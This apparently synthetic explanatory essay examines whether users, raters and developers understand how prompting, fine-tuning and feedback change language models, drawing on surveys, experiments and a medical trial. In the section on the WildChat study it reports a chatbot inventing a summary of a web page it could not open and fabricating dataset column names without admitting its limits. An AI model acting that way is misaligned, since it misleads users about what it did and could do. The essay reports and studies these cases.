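# Whether humans understand how they influence AI systems through prompting, fine-tuning and feedback

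## What counts as understanding one's influence on an AI system?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People influence these systems mainly by typing text for the model to answer (prompting), training it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning), and judging its answers in a form that later training can use (feedback). Anyone who has used a chatbot has prompted one, and many have given feedback by clicking a thumbs-up. It is harder to tell whether they knew what they were doing, partly because "knowing" can mean several things here, and a person may know in one sense but not in others.

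### How the three channels act

A model's answer depends on two things. One is the prompt x, meaning all the text in front of the model: the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation and usually a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's text and that the user seldom sees. The other is the weights w, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that stay fixed while somebody chats. Together they give every possible answer y a probability, p(y | x, w). Because the model builds its answer one fragment at a time, this probability is a product:

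p(y | x, w) = p(y₁ | x, w) × p(y₂ | x, y₁, w) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂, w) × …

If the first fragment has a probability of 0.6 and the second has a probability of 0.5 given the first, the pair has a probability of 0.3. Chat products usually pick fragments at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers, and a single reply is poor evidence of what a prompt does.

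Prompting changes only x. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can pick up a pattern from demonstrations in its prompt without any update to its parameters (weights). The demonstrations influence the model only while they are in the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, w. The developer collects prompts with the answers the model should give and measures how improbable the current model makes those answers, usually as the average of −log p over the fragments of an answer. This number is zero if the model is certain to produce exactly that text, and it grows as the text becomes less likely. An algorithm changes the weights slightly to lower this number, then moves on to the next batch. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) took 300 such steps with 32 examples in each. Because the same weights produce the answers to all prompts,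 a correction meant for a question about biomedicine can also change the answer to a request for a birthday poem. Researchers use the term "generalisation" for this carry-over to situations outside the training examples.

Prompting and fine-tuning are not quite interchangeable, so a developer can't assume that something tried out in a prompt will work the same way once it is trained in. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025) gave models the same information both ways and found that models could generally do more with it when it was in the prompt. Fine-tuned models sometimes failed at simple reversals of the relations they had just learned, though there were exceptions.

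Feedback changes w too, by way of a score. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, judge answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and can then give any answer a number, R(x, y). In reinforcement learning the language model tries out answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights towards those that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write out where this ends if it reaches its optimum:

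new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. The higher-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5. The rater's reasons for liking an answer aren't part of this calculation. They affect the model only to the extent that the score tracks them, and anything else the score happens to track also affects the model.

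### One wish by three routes

The actual influence of a change on a trait, such as the length of a model's answers, is the average of that trait with the change minus the average without it, other things being equal. The intended influence is the difference the person wanted. For example, someone who wants shorter answers intends length to fall and, probably without thinking about it, intends accuracy and everything else to stay the same.

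An instruction to "keep it short" typed into a chat affects one person for the rest of that conversation. If a developer puts the same words into a system prompt, they affect every customer of the product until somebody deletes them. The instruction can change more than the length of answers, and what else it changes depends on the task. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, asked 17 models factual questions and questions built on false or satirical reports, under neutral instructions and under instructions to be brief. Brevity made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the models, and resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20%. They suggest that rejecting a false claim takes some nuance or justification, which models leave out when told to be brief.

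Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite. He told models to solve mathematical problems in under 50 words and answer reading questions in under 10, and the larger models' accuracy rose by 26 points. However, he had chosen these 115 problems from 1,485 because larger models did worse on them than small ones, so brevity had more room to help than to hurt. Even on these problems, telling models to give only the answer, with no reasoning, lowered accuracy. The two results are compatible, but together they mean that someone who types "keep it short" can't be sure whether this will raise or lower accuracy.

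Now suppose that a developer fine-tunes the model on 500 questions with short answers. Everyone who uses the resulting model gets shorter answers, on every subject, until the developer replaces it. Shi and colleagues in effect ran a larger version of this when they tried to teach three small models new facts. They used 9,600 question-and-answer pairs per subject, with answers of about 30 tokens (a token is a word or word fragment). The models learned facts, but they also stopped answering at length. The median reply on a test of instruction-following shrank from 190 words to 20, and the score on that test fell by 45 points. One prompt asked for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote. The model wrote 155 words before training, but afterwards it wrote a single eight-word sentence that started with a capital letter.

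Scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Training on 500 examples would presumably do less damage, but the experiment does not show how much less. Shi and colleagues avoided most of the damage by mixing in the original model's own answers to general instructions and training the new model to stay close to them, which cut the average loss across five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4.

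Giving a thumbs-up to each short answer is the slowest and least direct way to get shorter answers. The clicks don't change the current conversation. If the company trains on them, it pools them with everyone else's, and the result affects all users of a later model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pool at Meta, where users gave a heart to roughly one chatbot message in a thousand and the team trained a reward model on a million examples. One person's preference for short answers has very little effect in a pool that large.

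Other users' feedback may also push the model in the opposite direction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in live use, reports that people often gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end of a conversation but not to an early clarifying question, so a model that predicted their thumbs-up favoured wordy replies over clarifying questions. This is consistent with *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023), which showed that training on human preferences often made answers longer, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from that training.

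A score that expresses the wish cleanly can still have unintended effects. Lamparth and colleagues left out the clicks and subtracted points from the reward for every token, up to eight points per hundred tokens. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither shift occurred in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused them. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it. This was one small model, with four runs per setting, but the drop in accuracy is large, and here too the multiple-choice score stayed flat.

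### Four things that "understanding" can mean

A person may know that they have an influence on an AI system (awareness). They may be able to say beforehand what it will be (prediction), explain afterwards what caused a change (explanation), or produce the effect they want (control).

Awareness is the easiest kind of understanding to acquire. *Beyond the prompt* (Benhammou, 2025) surveyed 35 users, and 71% said they knew that their feedback contributes to training. The respondents were few, mostly well educated, and recruited through LinkedIn and WhatsApp, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public. They also didn't have to explain what any particular thumbs-up would do.

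People normally predict what a system will do from a mental model, their own picture of how it works, but they can also use a statistical forecast that involves no such picture. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten successive versions of Meta's chat model, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions from real users. They could therefore tell before a release whether hearts would go up. When they trained a model to get hearts, it received up to 28% more of them. However, the forecast covered only hearts. The team found by reading the answers that the tone had turned bubbly. With too much of this training, the model began ending answers with "Bye! Sending Love!"

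That closing line has a plausible explanation, since Meta's users often left a heart as they ended a conversation. But an older experiment shows how a plausible explanation can be wrong. Someone might write an instruction for judging whether one sentence follows from another, train a model on a few examples with the instruction attached, see the accuracy rise, and conclude that the model is following the instruction. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) reports that substituting an instruction for a different task, judging whether the second sentence paraphrased the first, made no practical difference, however many examples the model had. The person who wrote the correct instruction would have control and could predict the result, but their explanation would be wrong.

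Wording did matter in that experiment, since an instruction about sentiment did worse. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), human participants who received an irrelevant instruction did almost as well as those who received the right one, because they worked out the task from the material. Models may do something similar, which would make their behaviour more sensible but would not make the prompt's author right about why the prompt worked.

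The gap between control and explanation persists in today's models, which are much stronger than those of 2021. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for prompts unrelated to the task. One language model wrote candidates about tone, ritual or persona, a filter removed any that contained words from the subject (such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics), and the search kept the best scorers and varied them for three rounds. The weights of the model under test never changed. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the winning prompts averaged 73% across seven tests, against 68% for prompts that an optimiser had tailored to each task and 60% for the best general-purpose technique. On a small Llama model, they only matched the best general-purpose technique. Some of the gain may have a mundane cause, such as answers in a format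 that the marking program can read, but nobody could have explained why a prompt won by reading it.

Feedback can also improve a model for reasons researchers have not established. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized for mathematics, with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. There are three competing explanations. A quirk of the training algorithm may amplify the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The model may have seen the test questions before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of their text. Or the gain may reflect how strong the model was to begin with. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, and the question remains open.

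Influence on an AI system is hard to understand partly because an intervention's effect also depends on the model that receives it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two stages of the same model, one from the end of its initial training and one from slightly later, received identical answers and identical random rewards but had different outcomes. Understanding the feedback alone is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

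Even a developer who only wants control needs an explanation, because without one she does not know where the effect stops. Random rewards did little for models of other families and made some worse, and most of the gain vanished on a newer set of competition problems. Batorski and colleagues found that their prompts were highly specific to the model and test used to find them. Trial and error can also miss the best prompt. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studied very simple predictors of zeros and ones, for which theory gives the best prompt exactly. Expert demonstrations, the natural thing to try, did worse than that prompt. Experimental search picked the right prompt only about 80% of the time, even with 100,000 trial runs per candidate.

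### What users, raters and developers can observe

How well people can understand their influence on an AI system depends on what they can see. Users see their own prompts and the answers, normally one per prompt. They rarely see the system prompt, and they cannot tell what the model would have written without it. Raters see the answers they judge, and paid raters also have guidelines. But their scores are pooled with other people's, and few raters ever see the resulting model. Developers see the most. They have the training data and the scores, and they can run a model with and without a change on thousands of prompts, but they find only the effects they think to measure.

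Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a real attempt to get shorter answers. In April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. In response to user complaints, Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

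The line does not explain all of the complaints, which began in early March, before it existed. Anthropic also traced them to two other changes. Users noticed that something was wrong but had no way to identify the cause. The developers could identify it, but they had not predicted the effect and investigated only because users reported problems.

Specialists who try to correct a model's biases have a similar blind spot. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing an unwanted bias from a reward, such as a preference for long answers. None reported the evidence needed to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved to another trait.

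The sensible way to test understanding is to compare what a person intended or predicted with what was measured, giving no credit for confidence or a persuasive explanation. This test is imperfect because people seldom write down their predictions. Their intentions often have to be used instead, and a person can want an outcome without expecting it. The comparison also covers only the effects that were measured. For example, a developer who wanted shorter answers and got them was right about length but doesn't yet know whether accuracy changed.

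## What do users believe their prompts do?

Researchers study what people expect their prompts to do by examining the prompts they write and asking them how they think chatbots work. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of people with no AI expertise who were trying to design prompts, found that novices test too little and instruct a model much as they would a person. They expected a plain description of what they wanted to be enough, and when the output was poor, they tended to blame the model's abilities rather than their own wording.

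These habits probably reinforce each other. Someone who explains a task to a colleague and sees it done properly has no reason to repeat the request as a check. But a chatbot's answers vary, so one good answer may be luck, and a novice who gives up after one failure may have abandoned a good prompt.

More checking would not have solved the whole problem, though, because seeing that a prompt has failed evidently doesn't tell a beginner what to change. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 120 beginning programmers at three academic institutions wrote and edited prompts for a model that produces code. The problems were at the students' level, and a program checked the results, so nobody had to judge whether the code was right. The students still struggled to write and edit prompts.

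### Picturing the model as a person

Picturing the model as a person ought to affect how people word their requests, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Generative AI in Training and Coaching* (2025) asked five people how they would request a picture of a flipchart with a given inscription. The participant who saw the tool as most human-like left it room to interpret the request, while one who saw it as a neutral tool wrote clear, precise instructions. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and an open request is not necessarily worse if the person wants ideas.

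Kumar (2025), in *The Limits of Goal-Setting Theory in LLM-Driven Assessment*, tested whether thinking of ChatGPT as a human marker leads to correct predictions. According to goal-setting theory in psychology, specific goals make people's performance less variable. A lecturer who thinks of ChatGPT this way should therefore expect its marks to become more consistent as the instructions become more detailed. Kumar had ChatGPT mark 29 student answers with four versions of a prompt, ran each version six times, and measured how far the runs agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.82 with only the basic task description, 0.83 with a rubric (a marking guide) added, 0.75 with a model solution added, and 0.77 with both. The spread of the agreement scores did not change significantly.

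A lecturer who added a model solution to make the AI's marking more consistent would therefore have made it less consistent. The study doesn't show that the AI differs from human markers, because it included none, and a model solution might have made some of them less consistent too. Consistent marks can also be wrong. The 15 comparisons for each prompt came from only six runs, so the differences are less certain than the significance test implies. Kumar also assumed, without asking any non-experts, that they expect the AI to work like a human marker.

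### How people think a chatbot finds its answers

Many people seem to think instead that the chatbot retrieves something that already exists. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, ran a poll on AI with Tavern Research in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a later analysis of the data, gives the sample as 2,301 American adults, weighted to be nationally representative. According to Searchlight, one question asked "what actually happens when you ask a tool like ChatGPT a question". The tool looks up an exact answer in a database, according to 45% of respondents, while 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If respondents could pick only one option, at most about a third picked anything else, including anyone who was unsure.

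Someone who believes a chatbot retrieves answers from a database would make several wrong predictions. They would expect the same question to get the same answer every time. They would think wording matters only for finding the right entry, so they would not realize that asking for a short answer can affect whether it is true. They might also trust a fluent answer too much, because they would assume somebody had written and checked it. However, many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so the idea that they look things up is less wrong than it used to be.

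Other research also shows signs of this belief. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which users of an AI assistant for finding information commonly expected it to follow fixed rules, such as decision trees or database lookups. It also cites work on beginning programmers who pictured the AI as a database and so could not explain why the same prompt gave them a different program the second time.

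Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots came first with 29%, while robots and science fiction got 8% and search engines got 3%. This poll is newer and larger than Searchlight's, but it measured associations, so it neither confirms nor updates Searchlight's figures on how people think a chatbot produces its answers.

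### Asking for what the system cannot do

A belief stated in a poll may have no effect on what a person types. O'Brien and colleagues therefore searched real conversations for requests that make sense only if the chatbot has an ability it lacked. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run programs or access earlier conversations.

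The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then read the candidates by hand. After removing duplicates and conversations that weren't in English, they had 754 left, of which 450 contained at least one such request. In 221 conversations the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read something on the internet, usually a page whose address they had pasted in. In 85 the user treated it as a calculator, in 84 they asked it to run code, and in 62 they asked for a picture, a chart or other non-text output. Other mistakes were rare. For example, only eight conversations contained a request that relied on memory of an earlier chat.

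The chatbot's replies often failed to correct users who assumed it could open links. After one user linked to a page of documentation, the model listed "key points" that described a different method from the one on the page. Another user asked for a program to read a weather dataset from a link. The model invented the column names and, when the program crashed, advised the user to check that the columns existed. Explicit refusals, such as "I cannot browse the internet", appeared in only 138 of the 450 conversations (31%). This count came from a search for set phrases, so it misses subtler acknowledgements.

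Users may be more likely to learn what a model can't do when it refuses explicitly. The model did so in 63% of the conversations where users wanted pictures or other non-text output, but in only 25% of those where they wanted it to read from the internet. Using internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users, O'Brien and colleagues found that 18% of those who expected internet access did so again in another conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for non-text output repeated that request. A missing picture is obvious, but an invented summary of a web page looks just like a real one, so users may keep a false belief when nothing visibly goes wrong. But the researchers point out that users whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the chatbot, and so disappeared from the data, without learning anything.

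These numbers don't measure the share of users who are mistaken. The screening missed some cases, and a user who asks a chatbot to draw a horse may only want to see what happens. Others apparently pasted in a whole homework assignment without considering which parts the chatbot could do. O'Brien and colleagues also left out requests they could not interpret, such as the common question of whether a piece of code "works". The person asking may believe that the chatbot runs the code, or may just want an opinion. In one conversation, the user pasted in more than 6,000 words of code and old chat. This could have been an informed choice or a sign of what researchers call the monotonicity belief, the idea that more information always improves the result. Kumar's marking experiment is a small counterexample to that belief.

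Most of these mistakes concern a particular product rather than language models in general. In 2023, OpenAI gave paying users of GPT-4 a tool for running Python, at first as an option. Whether ChatGPT could run a program that year therefore depended on the user's subscription and settings, even when the request was the same. A user can understand language models quite well and still be wrong about which tools a company has connected to a particular one.

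### The instructions users do not see

Companies also influence the answers through the system prompt, which generally takes precedence over what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 users, of whom 43% said they knew that system prompts exist, 45% said they had suspected something of the kind, and only 12% had been completely unaware.

The sample was probably better informed than the public. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average, and 44% used AI at least daily. The survey also explained system prompts with real examples, and anyone who read the explanation before answering could easily have felt they had already suspected what it said. Even so, the result is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that users do not know.

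Users mostly can't know what the system prompt contains. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, some from companies and most from public collections, including many that users had extracted from chatbots or written for customised ones. They sorted the contents into seven topics: the AI's role, its abilities and special knowledge, its communication style, safety and legal compliance, technical operation, general values, and the quality of its answers. Users try to control several of these themselves. Anthropic's nine published prompts averaged nearly 12,000 characters, so a user's one-line request about tone follows several pages of instructions, some of which may also be about tone.

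The hidden part of a prompt can change while the user's part stays the same. Neumann and colleagues tracked the published system prompt of "Ask Grok", a function of xAI's chatbot, through one week in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a similar one. On 15 July it removed a line about dry humour and vulgarity and added one telling the model to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. A person who asked the same political question at the start and end of that week could have received different answers because of these edits. Seeing only the two answers, they might have attributed the difference to chance, a new model or a small change in their own phrasing.

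So most of these users knew about system prompts, but this did little to help them predict or explain the AI's behavior. They seemed to notice this gap, since 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts and 79% wanted some control over them. But only 27% wanted to see the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. Most participants saw risks in system prompts, above all bias. Among the 17% who saw none, some argued that the AI "understands the prompts quite well", which is again how someone might describe a competent employee.

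### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial led from Oxford and published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, showed how much users' choices can worsen results. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain them.

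In one scenario, a 20-year-old man develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The text also gave his medical history and personal details such as his degree course. Participants had to act as if this were happening at home. They chose between self-care, a routine visit to a family doctor, urgent primary care, going to hospital and calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses for each of the four groups.

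The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models and collected 60 responses per model for each scenario. The table compares these results with what the same models produced in conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
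|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o and Command R+ chose correctly significantly more often on their own than people did with their help. Llama 3 also did slightly better on its own, but the difference could have been chance.

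What users left out can directly explain less than half of the gap, though the trial doesn't give an exact figure. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 95% of the answers to the full scenario, about 69% of the conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers, a total drop of at least 60 points. About 26 of those points arose because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation, and users' omissions can directly explain only this part. The other 34 or more points arose mostly because participants did not pass on a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

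Omissions do not explain all of that first part either. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. But the models also made mistakes. In two conversations the model gave a correct answer first and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details, and in two others it focused on a single word that was not central to the case. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

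Omissions may also have contributed to the second part of the gap. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants therefore had to choose from mostly wrong suggestions, which a fuller description might have improved. In their final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

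The participants had the information, because the doctors had written it out for them, but they had to decide which parts the model needed. One possible explanation for the incomplete messages is that people open a conversation with a chatbot as they would with a doctor, by naming the main complaint and waiting for questions. This works with a doctor, who knows what to ask next. Some participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully reply. The way two users justified their choices suggested that they had treated the model as a person. But the trial was not designed to measure what participants believed about chatbots, and people playing a patient may make less effort than people who are ill.

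All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, which would reduce the effect of incomplete messages, but it is less clear that they would help people choose from the suggestions. Higher scores on medical tests would not show whether newer models help the public more, because Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients got better results than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. A developer who relied on simulated users would have overestimated how well the public could use the same chatbot.

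### Does a wrong theory lead to a bad prompt?

None of these studies shows that people write poor prompts because they misunderstand AI systems. Searchlight asked people what they believed but didn't look at their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues had the prompts but guessed at the beliefs behind them. Bean and colleagues had prompts and results but didn't compare participants who held different theories of how a chatbot works.

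Users with a more accurate idea of how a model works may not write better prompts. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT searches a database might carefully type in every symptom to find the right entry, and get an excellent answer, while someone who can explain how a model predicts the next word might type only "bad headache, what is it?" The same belief may also lead to different prompts. Of two users who treat the model as a person, one may leave things unsaid and the other may explain the background fully, as they would to a new colleague.

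*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether understanding how an AI writing assistant works helps people write with it. The 48 participants knew little about such assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how the text already on the page and the user's instructions affect the suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The assistant, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers made two in every five contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

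Rismani and colleagues expected the participants who knew how the system worked to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write better letters. They understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept a larger share of the faulty suggestions. The researchers suggest that feeling they understood the system may have made people trust it too much.

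The experiment was small, and its result may not be stable. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who had learned how the system worked and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main experiment, only 42% of the people who had learned how the system worked were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but native speakers might be quicker to spot a grammatical mistake. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that understanding does harm, but it does count against the assumption that understanding the system correctly will by itself lead to better results.

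The explanation in the video also had little to do with the task. Knowing how an assistant generates a sentence does not help a user notice that the verb is wrong, whereas a warning that two suggestions in five contain a mistake probably would. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues review is consistent with this. People who took advice from an AI system made better decisions when they had an accurate idea of its strengths and weaknesses, and players who judged an AI partner's abilities more accurately won more often in a cooperative game. In both cases the useful knowledge was about what the system could and could not do. A user can know this while being wrong about how the system works, or understand how it works and still not know this.

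## Which deliberate prompting techniques change the answer?

People who don't know how a chatbot works can still use it well if they get good advice about what to type. Popular advice includes being polite, offering the model a tip, threatening it, telling it that it is an expert, and asking it to think step by step. Researchers test such advice by asking the same model the same questions with and without the extra words. Asking for step-by-step reasoning has the best record of the five, but it does little for models that already reason before they answer.

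### Politeness, threats and money

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones. It got 80.8% right when the questions were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a gap of four points, or two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar ran a test of the same design ten times in February 2026, the gap was only 0.4 points.

The new runs appeared in an expanded *Mind Your Tone* (2026), which also reports tests of four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, asking each question ten times in each of seven tones. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the tones.

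| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. A user who learned from Gemini 2.5 Flash that threats help would get worse results by using them on the other three models. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by ten points. The prompts told the models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so the results may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

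Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions from six subjects, ten times each in three tones. Rudeness lowered the accuracy of the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects. When the researchers pooled the subjects, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". They counted how many questions each model got right on all 100 attempts, on at least 90, and on at least 51. Comparing the two prompts for two models at three thresholds gave six comparisons, and only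 one showed a significant difference. The share of questions that GPT-4o mini got right on at least 51 attempts was about six percentage points higher with "please".

The advice to offer a tip goes back at least to 2023. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) credits a social media post with inspiring its tests of tips from $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered money to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudoku puzzles and copying distorted text, 20 times each under every prompt. They got 68.6% right when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer, 68.1% when it ruled out payment, and 68.5% when it didn't mention money. With 3,680 answers per prompt, the experiment could have missed an average effect of about one percentage point,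 but not a large one.

The experiment by Belotti and colleagues shows only that an offer of fifty cents did not improve the results. They explain this by saying that a model always works at full effort, because the words of the prompt don't alter the underlying computation. Their result doesn't establish that, since a prompt can change how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is one way of working harder.

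### Why one trial misleads

The Wharton averages hide large effects on single questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on one question differed by 61 percentage points between "please" and "I order you", and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. These were among the largest gaps across the 198 questions, but each phrasing was tried 100 times, so chance can't plausibly explain them.

Meincke and colleagues don't know why this happens with particular questions. The model may find two answers almost equally likely, so that a slight change in their probabilities can decide which one it gives. Any change in wording may cause such a shift. If the direction of the shift depends on the question rather than on politeness, gains and losses will roughly cancel over a whole test.

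A hypothetical example shows how this affects someone who tries a prompt once. Suppose "please" makes answers much better on 10 questions out of 100, makes them much worse on another 10, and makes no difference on the other 80. A user picks one question at random and tries each phrasing once.

| Number of questions | Chance of a right answer with "please" | Chance with "I order you" | Only "please" succeeds | Only "I order you" succeeds |
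|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 64% | 4% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| All 100 | 50% | 50% | 26.8% | 26.8% |

In the first row, for example, the chance that only "please" succeeds is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Over the whole test the phrasing has no average effect, yet 53.6% of users would see one phrasing succeed and the other fail. Half of these users would conclude that politeness works and half that giving orders does. Most would have seen only chance variation, since 40 of the 53.6 percentage points come from questions on which the phrasing makes no difference.

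Repeating the trial on the same question removes the luck of a single try, but it can make the user more confident in a false conclusion. A user who happened to pick a question on which "please" helps, and tried each phrasing 100 times, would find a real gain of about 60 points and might then expect it on every question. To learn whether a phrase helps in general, the user has to try it on many different questions, and hardly anybody does that just to get one answer.

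### Expert roles and step-by-step reasoning

Telling a model that it is an expert changes its manner more reliably than its knowledge. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert roles on six models. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, which a language model marked out of ten, long expert descriptions raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. On one test, giving models the role of "Safety Monitor" raised the share of harmful requests they refused from 53% to 71%.

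These results suggest how a user could come to believe that expert roles help. In one example, a model drafting an email to ask a supervisor for feedback added a subject line and a numbered list of points when given the role of a writing expert, and the email's mark rose from seven to nine. Someone who saw this might reasonably expect a medical expert role to produce better facts, but the knowledge test doesn't support that. Findings elsewhere are mixed. Hu and colleagues cite a test of 162 roles that found no reliable benefit, while *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also cites work in which roles improved reasoning.

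Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight techniques on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, with one answer per question. Eight of their models did no separate reasoning before answering. Asking these models to think step by step gave 52.7% accuracy, compared with 48.3% when asking for the answer alone. Asking them to think step by step "as a reliability engineer" gave 52.5%, so the role did not improve accuracy.

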